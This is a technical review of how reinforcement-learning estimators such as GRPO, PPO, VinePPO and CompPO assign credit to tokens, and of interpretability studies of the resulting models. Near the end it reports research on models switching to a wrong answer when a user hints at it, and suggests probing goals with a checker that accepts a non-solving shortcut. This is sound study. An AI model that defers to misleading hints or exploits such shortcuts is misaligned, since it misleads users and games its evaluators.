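The backward pass starts at the output layer with the difference between the token the model wrote and the probabilities it gave. It runs down through the layers at position k and branches at each attention layer. If d is the gradient at the attention output oₖ, the gradient is αₖₜ d at the value vector uₜ and αₖₜ (uₜ − oₖ) · d at the query-key score. Both gradients continue into the lower layers at position t, and from there to earlier positions.

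Suppose position k gives 90% of its attention to one earlier position and 10% to another. The first position's value vector then receives 90% of d. The signal to the query-key match is scaled by only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 when attention is evenly split. Once a head's attention is concentrated on one position, a later token therefore mainly trains the value vector at that position rather than the match.

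Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this precise by imagining a separate copy of the parameters, θₜ, at each position. Since the real model uses the same parameters everywhere, the gradients for the copies add up:

∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ) = Σₜ≤ₖ ∂ log π(aₖ | sₖ) / ∂θₜ

The terms with t < k train earlier computation, with the text held fixed. A weight on a late token therefore trains the model to record an earlier insight in a form that later positions can use. Whether the model writes the insight depends mainly on the weight of the insight's own tokens.

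Wu and colleagues tested what these terms do by removing most of them, so that no later token could train earlier hidden states. In one artificial task, a small transformer had to compute a number that was useless for its current prediction but needed at later positions. The loss was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 without the terms, close to the 1.26 that a model gets by always outputting zero. On ordinary text the terms mattered much less. A GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with them and 3.40 without, though the gap grew in larger models.

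In supervised fine-tuning, this route also helps identify useful tokens. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) scored each token by how well its gradient matched the gradient on held-out examples, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the top half. Scoring by both the token's own loss and its effect, through attention, on the next 32 tokens gave an average of 56.2. The token's own loss alone gave 54.7, the attention route alone 52.9, and a random half of the tokens 48.8.

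However, some of the gradient that flows back goes to tokens that aren't part of the reasoning. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) found that gradients into keys, and especially into value vectors, spike at the first token of the text. Many attention heads attend heavily to that token whatever the text is about.

### An insight and its copies

In one example, the second step of a correct four-step solution contains the insight, and the later steps copy it. The poor critic in the table uses λ = 0 and predicts 0.40, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.50 before each step in turn.

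| | Restatement | Insight | Copying | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, before and after | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99, 1 |
| Weight from a group baseline | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Average weight from step-level rollouts | 0 | +0.58 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Weight from the poor critic | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.50 |

Tokens with the same weight can change the model by different amounts, because the gradient on the chosen token's logit is the weight times 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Suppose the insight begins with a token of probability 0.25. With the group baseline's weight of 0.60, the gradient on that token's logit is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. For a copied token with the same weight and probability 0.99, it is 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006, which is 1/75 as large. The gradient that the copied token sends back through attention is therefore small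 too.

With the poor critic, the insight's token gets a push of only about 0.02. If the final step is equally likely to open with "so" or "therefore", the chosen word gets a push of 0.25. Training then mostly adjusts the wording of the conclusion and whatever earlier computation affected it.

### Why unbiased estimators should train the same computations

The expected gradient has one entry for every parameter in the model, including the matrices that produce queries, keys and value vectors. Two estimators with the same expected gradient push each parameter equally on average, so a difference in their token weights is not evidence that rollouts build reasoning circuits while GRPO builds copying circuits.

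The proof that a baseline cancels holds for each entry of the gradient separately, so it also covers the gradient that passes through attention. Suppose the copied token has probability 0.99, the alternatives would work equally well, and the weight is +0.60 whichever token the model writes. In 100 visits to that state, the model writes the copied token 99 times, and each update pushes that token up by 0.006, or 0.594 in all. The model writes something else once, and that update pushes the copied token down by 0.594. The signals to earlier keys and value vectors cancel in the same way.

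If a copying mistake would ruin the answer, the gradient contributions do not cancel completely, and the true gradient trains the model to copy carefully. GRPO without its normalisations, PPO with λ = 1 and VinePPO all train this to the same degree on average. Anyone who expects finer credit to produce different internal computations therefore has to explain where the difference comes from.

### Six ways for differences to enter

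Critic bias can substantially change the direction of an estimator's average update. If the estimator's gradient alignment is c, the part of its average update perpendicular to the true gradient is √(1 − c²)/c times as long as the part along it. This ratio is about a third at c = 0.95 and slightly more than 1 at c = 0.7. The matched comparison measured c only in small control networks.

Sampling noise may be larger still in a single update. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each new gradient with the optimiser's running average of past gradients and found a cosine of 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. They attribute the low cosine in reinforcement learning to a target that shifts as the policy changes, but noise could also produce it. If the true gradient were steady and the optimiser used its usual averaging, the noise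 variance would have to be about 400 times the squared length of the average gradient to bring the cosine below 0.01.

The noise in each update would then be 20 times as long as the signal. Over 400 equal steps, the signal adds up to 400 units, and the noise, which grows with the square root of the number of steps, also reaches 20 × √400 = 400. Even two runs with the same estimator would end with parameter changes whose cosine was only 0.5. Comparing one GRPO model with one VinePPO model is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the estimators unless the experimenters repeat both runs. Uniform weights also add noise to copying and phrasing, which step-level rollouts largely do not affect, so the parameters used for those tasks should change more under GRPO, but in no consistent direction.

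Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step from a batch, because the policy has not yet changed. On later steps it restricts uncertain tokens more than confident ones. With the usual limit of 1.2 times the old probability, a token that began above 0.83 can never reach the limit, since no probability exceeds 1. Clipping can therefore stop an insight's first token from becoming more likely, but not a confidently copied token. It may affect few tokens, and *Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) treated a clipped share of 14% as a warning sign and lowered the learning rate. Even so, the clipped tokens are likely to include important choices.

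Normalising by the group's standard deviation probably matters little. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, it shifted less than 3% of the update towards very easy and very hard problems. Even if those problems trained separate parameters, the cosine similarity between the updates with and without normalisation would be about 0.999, assuming gradient lengths are proportional to each share of the update. Dividing by solution length can have a larger effect, because computations that occur mainly in long solutions, such as checking and starting again, could lose much of their training signal.

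**The optimiser's rescaling** breaks the argument even for unbiased estimators. AdamW, the standard optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so the average step is roughly

mean / √(mean² + variance)

Suppose two parameters both have a mean gradient of 1. If one estimator gives both gradients a standard deviation of 10, both parameters take steps of 0.1. If another estimator with the same mean gradients gives standard deviations of 3 and 1, the steps are 0.32 and 0.71, so the second parameter trains more than twice as fast as the first.

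Mukherjee and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, which has no such rescaling. With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, the average score was 70.0, compared with 69.5 for AdamW. AdamW changed about 9% of the parameters by more than 0.00001, while plain gradient descent changed only about 0.01% by that much. The contrast was similar with PPO. So the optimiser can greatly alter which parameters move with little effect on accuracy, although many tiny changes and a few larger ones might produce similar computations.

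They also found that AdamW's divisors varied 22 times less in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning, and suggested that rescaling matters less in reinforcement learning. But they measured absolute spread, which would also be 22 times smaller if every divisor were 22 times smaller. The relative sizes of the steps would then not change.

Small differences can become large over many updates, because each policy generates its own training data. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) studied a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The best action started with a probability of about 0.6%. The paper compared two baselines with the same expected gradient and the same variance, one above the variance-minimising baseline and one equally far below it. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs found the best action. With the lower one, some runs settled permanently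 on the action worth 0.7.

A low baseline makes most weights positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tried, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that reducing this behaviour may matter more than reducing variance. The strongest results use the natural policy gradient, which magnifies updates to rare actions, but Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour with the ordinary gradient.

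In the solution above, the group baseline of 0.40 is far too low after the model has written the key insight, because almost every continuation then succeeds. GRPO may therefore commit early to one of several equally good wordings. The baseline is about right at the start of the problem, where the model chooses a method. Path effects could determine which method the model ends up using, as they determined the outcome in the three-action problem, but nobody has shown that the choice of estimator has this effect in a language model.

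### The value-gradient hypothesis

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that methods without a critic work because the backward pass already carries information about value. While a critic gives one number for a state, the *value gradient* is a vector giving the direction in which to nudge a hidden state to raise the expected reward.

Their derivation assumes a *differentiable rollout*, in which every action is a smooth function of the state plus outside noise, and the next state and the reward are smooth too. With the noise held fixed, one can differentiate the reward back along the whole rollout. If gₜ is the signal that reaches state t, then

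gₜ = (effect on the reward at t) + (∂sₜ₊₁/∂sₜ)ᵀ gₜ₊₁

Averaged over the future noise, gₜ equals the value gradient.

Text violates the assumption, because a sampled token cannot change by a small amount. Asadulaev and colleagues reply that attention offers a smooth route around the sampling step. They bound the missing part of the state-to-state derivative by

C · √(H / log N)

where H is the entropy of the next token, N is the vocabulary size and C is an unspecified constant.

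This bound falls slowly as the model becomes more certain. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the square root is 0.24 when two tokens are equally likely and still 0.07 when one of the two has a probability of 99%. The errors also accumulate over later tokens, and they are largest at uncertain choices, where credit matters most.

The formulas use the final layer's hidden state, which later positions in a standard transformer never take as input, so no signal flows back to it from later tokens. They also pass the signal only from each position to the one before, although attention links distant positions directly. Using hidden states in lower layers and summing over all routes, as Wu and colleagues do, would avoid both problems.

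There is a simpler argument for the central claim, and it needs neither a smooth rollout nor an entropy bound. Let h be a hidden state in a lower layer. The probability of each continuation depends on h, so the log-probability identity from the first section gives

∂V/∂h = E[ (R − b) · ∂ log π(continuation | h) / ∂h ]

Leaving aside normalisation and clipping, GRPO's backward pass sends the quantity inside the brackets to h. This quantity is therefore an unbiased estimate of the value gradient. It already includes the effect of h on which tokens the model samples, through their probabilities.

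The hypothesis is therefore true but less informative than it sounds. In any one rollout, the signal is a single number, R − b, times the direction that makes all of the existing text more likely, both insight and filler. Information about value appears only in the average over many rollouts, which is the same for every unbiased estimator.

The experiments don't test credit across tokens either, because each answer is a single token. Asadulaev and colleagues took checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 from different stages of pretraining and trained each to copy a label (A, B, C or D). Their score, the estimated value-gradient signal multiplied by the remaining room for improvement, had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the gain from training. Combined with the starting reward, it had a correlation of 0.73 with the final reward. One could test credit across tokens more directly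 by slightly changing the hidden states at an insight, measuring the change in success with rollouts, and comparing that change with the averaged backward signal.

### Credit that follows attention

Shi, Kang and Zhu use the model's internal computation to set the weights themselves. Their method, CompPO, starts from GAE but multiplies λ by a *gate* κ that varies from token to token. If δᵤ is the change in the critic's prediction at token u, its contribution to the weight on an earlier token t is

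λᵘ⁻ᵗ · κₜ · κₜ₊₁ · … · κᵤ₋₁ · δᵤ

The gate depends on how concentrated the final layer's attention is. It is near 0.8 when all the attention goes to one position and near 0.2 when attention is spread evenly. A small critic reuses the policy's hidden states and attention, and the same gate sets how much the critic's prediction relies on earlier text.

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with five random seeds per version and measured final accuracy on 500 held-out problems:

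| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.8% |
| Constant gate, standard critic | 52.6% |
| Attention gate, standard critic | 55.2% |
| Constant gate, new critic | 56.4% |
| Attention gate shuffled between tokens, new critic | 58.7% |
| Gate that depends only on position, new critic | 59.7% |
| Full CompPO | 61.4% |

The full method beats the position-only gate by 1.7 points, which is good evidence that the match between gate and token matters. But that gain is less than a quarter of the full method's 7.6-point lead over GRPO. The shuffled gate, which is no longer tied to each token's computation, still beats a constant gate with the same mean by 2.3 points.

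The gate also seems unlikely to carry credit along the model's computation, because it measures how concentrated attention is but not where attention points. If a token attends to an insight 500 tokens back, its credit still has to pass through all 500 gates. With the average gate of 0.61 and λ = 0.95, only about 0.4% of the credit remains after ten tokens. Concentrated attention can also mean that a head is putting most of its attention on the first token, a weakness that Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

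The gate also shrinks the critic's training target. If the gate is a constant 0.61, the target ten tokens before the end of a correct solution is less than 1% of the reward. A critic that learned this target perfectly would give almost no information about an insight thousands of tokens earlier. The gain may therefore come more from noise reduction, from differences between the critic's predictions and its target, or from the rescaling of weights across the batch.

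Results at different batch sizes suggest that noise explains part of CompPO's lead over GRPO. Both methods used only 16 solutions per update, a batch size at which the matched comparison also favoured critics. On seven separate benchmarks, CompPO averaged 61.7% and GRPO 57.5%. A single GRPO run with 64 solutions per update reached 60.2%, closing most of that gap, but it still trailed CompPO by 5.2 points on the 500 held-out problems.

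Shi and colleagues suggest a future version of CompPO that would send credit directly along the links between tokens. CompPO's expected gradient is already biased because the gates and λ are below 1. It could therefore train different computations from GRPO even with unlimited samples, but the experiments measured accuracy and the critic's predictions, not the direction of the update.

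## What has been measured inside models trained with different estimators

To test whether the estimator changes a model's internal computations, a study would need to train at least two models from the same checkpoint, on the same problems and rewards, and vary only how the training code computes the weights on tokens. None of the studies in this section did this. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, or models whose training differed in several ways at once. Their results show what tends to change inside a model, but not how much of that change the estimator caused.

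### Stronger and more evenly spread connections

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured how strongly the parts of a model depend on one another. Each attention or feedforward block adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, and all later blocks read from that sum. One can therefore treat each block's contribution to a later block's input as a connection. A gradient estimates how much the loss would change without it:

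importance ≈ −(gradient at the later block's input) · (earlier block's output)

The loss was the average negative log-probability the model assigned to the tokens of its own solution. Zhang and colleagues used only problems that the model solved both before and after training, and only the opening part of each solution.

Three numbers summarise the connections. *Activation intensity* is their average absolute importance. *Information complexity* is the entropy of a histogram of the absolute importances, so it is higher when these values are spread over many sizes. *Kurtosis* is high when a few connections are far stronger than the rest.

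The study compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. The last pair used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and computes no advantages. The table shows how each measure changed on grade-school problems, over roughly the first tenth of an average solution.

| Starting model | Training | Intensity | Complexity | Kurtosis |
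|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | GRPO | +5% | +53% | −39% |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | +15% | +65% | −27% |
| Mistral | PPO | +12% | +77% | −27% |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 0% | +10% | −13% |

On other problem sets, the PPO and GRPO models mostly changed in the same directions. DPO lowered kurtosis but didn't consistently raise the other two measures. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO and GRPO training on fresh solutions from the current policy, while DPO uses a more static set of answers.

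The PPO pair differs from the two GRPO pairs about as much as the GRPO pairs differ from each other, so there is no sign of an estimator effect. An effect could still be hidden, because each pair had a different starting model and training data, and the Mistral run also used a learned reward for individual steps.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random. Accuracy reached 51.2% at a temperature of 0.6. At 1.0, it levelled off at around 36.5%, and all three internal measures changed less in the middle of training. They take this as evidence that the internal changes drive the gain in accuracy. But temperature also changes the solutions that the model learns from, which could affect accuracy and the internal measures separately.

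The experiment shows that the measures can differ between two runs with the same estimator. A gap between a PPO model and a GRPO model would therefore need to be larger than the gaps that other training settings produce before it could be attributed to the estimator.

### Two measures replicated and one did not

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, repeated the measurements on Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO training on mathematics, code and logic. They trained four versions, with and without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and with and without an extra loss term that encourages different kinds of task to depend on different parts of the model.

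Intensity rose and kurtosis fell in all 12 combinations of trained model and task type. Information complexity behaved erratically, as the results on the programming benchmark MBPP show:

| Model | Accuracy | Intensity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.3% | 0.00157 | 0.255 |
| GRPO | 47.6% | 0.00310 | 0.015 |
| GRPO with extra term | 50.6% | 0.00165 | 0.270 |
| GRPO with penalty | 48.4% | 0.00260 | 0.020 |
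| GRPO with both | 49.6% | 0.00273 | 0.011 |

The complexity measure doesn't track capability. All four trained models were more accurate than the starting model, but complexity fell by more than 90% in three of them and rose slightly in the fourth.

One possible cause is the way complexity is defined. If the histogram's bins are equally wide and extend to the largest value, one extreme connection in a single solution can push nearly all the others into the lowest bin. The entropy then drops to almost zero, even if the other connections have hardly changed.

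Intensity always rose, but the size of the rise was not informative either. Intensity nearly doubled with plain GRPO and rose by only 5% in the most accurate model, although both models used the same estimator, random seed and order of training data.

Tan and colleagues also distinguish activation from control. A block can produce a large output that has no effect on the probability of a correct solution, because the output points in a direction that later computation does not use. To measure control, they calculate how slightly scaling each block's output would change the log-probability of a known correct solution.

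The three kinds of task had almost the same activation pattern, with a similarity score of about 99.6 out of 100. Their control patterns were less alike, scoring 83.4 before training, 81.1 after plain GRPO and 68.9 after GRPO with the extra loss term. The 2.3-point drop after plain GRPO is smaller than the standard errors of about 4 points, so it is weak evidence that GRPO changed anything. The two trained versions differed only in the extra term, which makes the comparison between them the right kind of design for testing estimators. But each version was trained only once, so the comparison can't show how much the scores would vary between repeat runs of the same version.

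### Attention heads that come and go

Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which attend to the text in parallel. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tracked which heads mattered during training. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on the same mathematics problems, either with supervised fine-tuning on existing solutions or with GRPO.

Every 100 steps, they extracted a *circuit*, the set of connections with the highest importance scores on competition problems. A head counted as emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

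Fine-tuning added many heads, mostly in the middle and late layers. About half of them appeared in the first 100 steps, and most stayed. GRPO added only a few at a time, and many of these later dropped out. The number of new heads rose and fell roughly with the training reward.

Park and colleagues describe this as a search in which GRPO activates heads, evaluates them and prunes the ones that don't help. But each GRPO update adjusts all the heads together, so no step evaluates a single head. A simpler explanation is that a circuit includes only the top-ranked connections, so a head near the cut-off can enter or leave after a small change in its score. Repeating the GRPO run with other random seeds would show whether the same heads enter and leave the circuit each time.

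GRPO did not produce a small, changing set of attention heads in every model. In Llama-3.2-1B, it added many heads after step 500, spread across the early and middle layers, much as fine-tuning did.

Park and colleagues tested the heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on grade-school problems by scaling the output of the same heads in the starting model. Multiplying the output by 1.3 raised accuracy on MATH from 56% to 60%, but halving it raised accuracy to 63%. Halving also lowered the score on AIME 2024 from four of 30 problems (13.3%) to one (3.3%). These results show that the heads affect the model's answers, but not that strengthening them improves its reasoning.

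In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another model's solutions, switching off several emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. A head can therefore be part of a "reasoning circuit" without helping the model reach correct answers.

Park and colleagues didn't train a model with a critic. In their comparison of GRPO with fine-tuning, the training text also differs, because GRPO learns from the model's own solutions.

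### Units that predict success

Even without a critic, the policy's hidden states may contain information about value. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tested this with a *probe*, a small network that learns to predict the final reward from one layer's hidden state. They kept only the coordinates of the hidden state with the largest input weights in the probe, and the predictions remained about as good with less than 1% of the coordinates. They call these coordinates *value neurons*. A layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates, so 1% is about 36.

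Their main test used the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. They measured how often the probe scored a problem the model went on to solve higher than one it failed, where guessing would give 0.50. The probe averaged 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 0.62, so the probe may mostly be picking up how hard a problem looks, as the flat critics did.

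The score was mostly above 0.8 at the last token of a solution. By then the model has already written its answer, and signs of a confused or unfinished solution could help the probe.

#### Changes in value

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how value changes across each paragraph of a solution from the average hidden state within that paragraph. They estimated value, the chance of success, at each paragraph boundary by sampling continuations, as VinePPO does. Again, a small share of the coordinates was enough. They call these coordinates *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected.

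In two worked examples, one coordinate peaked when the model made a key deduction and dipped when it made a logical error. Over the whole test set, the relationship was much weaker. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.28 across layers. If all the changes were the same size and rises and falls were equally common, a correlation of 0.28 would mean predicting the direction correctly 64% of the time.

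Xu and colleagues kept only the paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, which should be easier to judge. With a threshold of 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.15. This selection may partly explain why their correlation at the 0.3 threshold was higher than the near-zero correlation that Liang and colleagues found for a PPO critic on the most common kinds of step.

The probe was still useful for choosing between possible next paragraphs. On MATH problems, using it to pick from four candidates gave an average accuracy of 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. When Xu and colleagues instead used the log-ratio between a trained model and its starting model, which has the same form as PRIME's token reward, accuracy was only 63.5%.

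#### Switching the value neurons off

Xu and colleagues tested whether SimpleRL-Zoo, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning, needs its value neurons. They set the top 1% of these neurons to zero in one layer at a time, for layers 2 to 5. The table shows the model's average accuracy on MATH problems.

| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random 1% | 74.6% |
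| 1% that best predict the next token | 76.4% |
| 1% with the largest feedforward output weights | 71.6% |
| 1% chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

The results for the value neurons ranged from 37.0% in layer 2 to 1.2% in layer 5. The model clearly depends on these coordinates, but not necessarily because they represent value. A coordinate can carry several kinds of information, and zero may be far from its normal range.

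As further evidence that the value neurons are specific to reward, Xu and colleagues report the effect of setting those in layer 2 to zero. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.0% on MATH and from 93.0% to 52.8% on grade-school problems. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

Differences in answer length could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the damage adds a 0.2% chance of a fatal error at each token. A five-token answer would then avoid such an error 99% of the time, but a 400-token solution would avoid one only 45% of the time. Damage with no special connection to reward could therefore ruin long solutions and leave factual recall intact. Comparing tasks with answers of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

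Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They note that a probe trained on different solutions might select different coordinates, and that the value neurons may just be neurons with unusually large activations. Setting coordinates chosen for their massive activations to zero in layer 2 left accuracy on MATH at 76.0%, which is evidence against the second possibility. A stronger test would shift the value neurons just enough to raise or lower the probe's prediction, then check whether the model behaves as if its chance of success had changed, for example by abandoning an approach.

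#### Overlap between two trained models

Xu and colleagues also trained probes on the original Qwen2.5-7B and on PPO-Zero, another model trained from it with reinforcement learning. For each pair of models, they divided the number of value neurons found in both by the number found in at least one.

| Share of coordinates selected | Chance | Original and SimpleRL-Zoo | Original and PPO-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero |
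|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.723 | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.429 | 0.408 | 0.362 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.236 |

In the last row, each trained model shares about 16 of its 36 value neurons with the original model, and the trained models share about 14 with each other. The overlap is far above chance, so many of these neurons probably carried information about success before reinforcement learning began.

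The smaller overlap between the trained models is weak evidence that they learned different things. Two probes trained on the same model with different solutions might also share only 14 coordinates, and without that comparison the measure has no baseline. The two models also came from different training pipelines, so the estimator might not be the cause of any real difference.

### Which parameters change

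*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training does not change all of a model's parameters, even with methods such as PRIME that allow every parameter to change. The choice to leave every parameter trainable often rests on the assumption that a large change in behaviour requires a large change to the model. The finding raises the question of whether different algorithms change the same parameters.

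To interpret such an overlap, one needs to know the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between runs that differ only in random seed. If a PPO run and a GRPO run each change a random 20% of the parameters, 20% of the parameters changed in one run will also change in the other by chance, so an overlap of 50% would be well above chance. But if two GRPO runs with different seeds also overlap by 50%, the choice of estimator has made no visible difference. If the GRPO runs overlap by 80%, the lower figure for PPO and GRPO would be evidence that the estimator affects which parameters change.

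Rounding can also produce overlap. Many models store their parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a change of less than about 0.2% of a parameter's size is rounded away. A large parameter therefore needs a larger update before its stored value changes. Two runs from the same starting model begin with the same large parameters, so they will tend to change the same smaller ones.

Even perfect overlap between the parameters two runs change wouldn't show that the runs strengthened the same computation. Suppose we train two copies of a model with GRPO, one to give right answers and the other to give wrong ones, starting with the same batch of solutions. Swapping the rewards 1 and 0 flips the sign of every weight R − r̄, so each entry of the first gradient also changes sign but keeps its size. Leaving aside weight decay, the first update changes the same parameters by the same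 amounts in both copies, but pushes their behaviour in opposite directions.

Conversely, two runs can change different parameters and have the same effect. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so doubling the matrix that produces the queries has the same effect on the score as doubling the one that produces the keys. One run could double only the first matrix and another only the second, with no overlap in the parameters they changed and identical outputs. For example, in the previous section's optimiser comparison, AdamW visibly changed far more parameters than plain gradient descent but led to about the same accuracy.

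For the same reason, changes in different places don't show that two models have different goals. Evidence about goals has to come from behaviour in cases where the goals would lead to different actions. For instance, one could give both models a problem where the checker accepts a shortcut that doesn't solve the problem.

### Moving a computation from one model to another

A more direct way to compare two models is to transfer part of the computation from one to the other and see whether the behaviour transfers too. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) did this in *Many Biases, One Circuit* for models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. They studied multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B."

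In three models, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs from a run without the hint reversed 69–92% of the switches to the wrong answer. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The mechanism seems to exist before post-training, since most of the base models also followed hints when the question was in plain text. Copying a base model's query and output weights for such heads into its post-trained version barely changed how often that version followed hints.

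The final stage of reinforcement learning increased the effect of the hints in 12 of 13 tests. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues took two models, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between each model's checkpoints from before and after this stage. The swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

Some early control swaps in random sets of Tulu's layers worked about as well, but those sets all included a layer with an important head from the circuit. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the circuit's main layers, none of the 20 random sets they tried in each model moved the effect by as much as 30%. This is good evidence that attention in the middle layers accounts for much of the change.

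The result also shows that a list of circuit heads can miss changes in how strongly a model uses them. Reinforcement learning strengthened or weakened the model's use of an existing mechanism, so the same heads could appear on the list before and after training.

Gupta and colleagues compared training stages using hints, and did not compare estimators or test long solutions. But their method would suit comparing GRPO, PPO and VinePPO from the same starting checkpoint. Researchers could train several models with each estimator, give them all the same partial solution, swap attention patterns between them just before a decisive step, and use rollouts to measure how each swap changes the chance of success.
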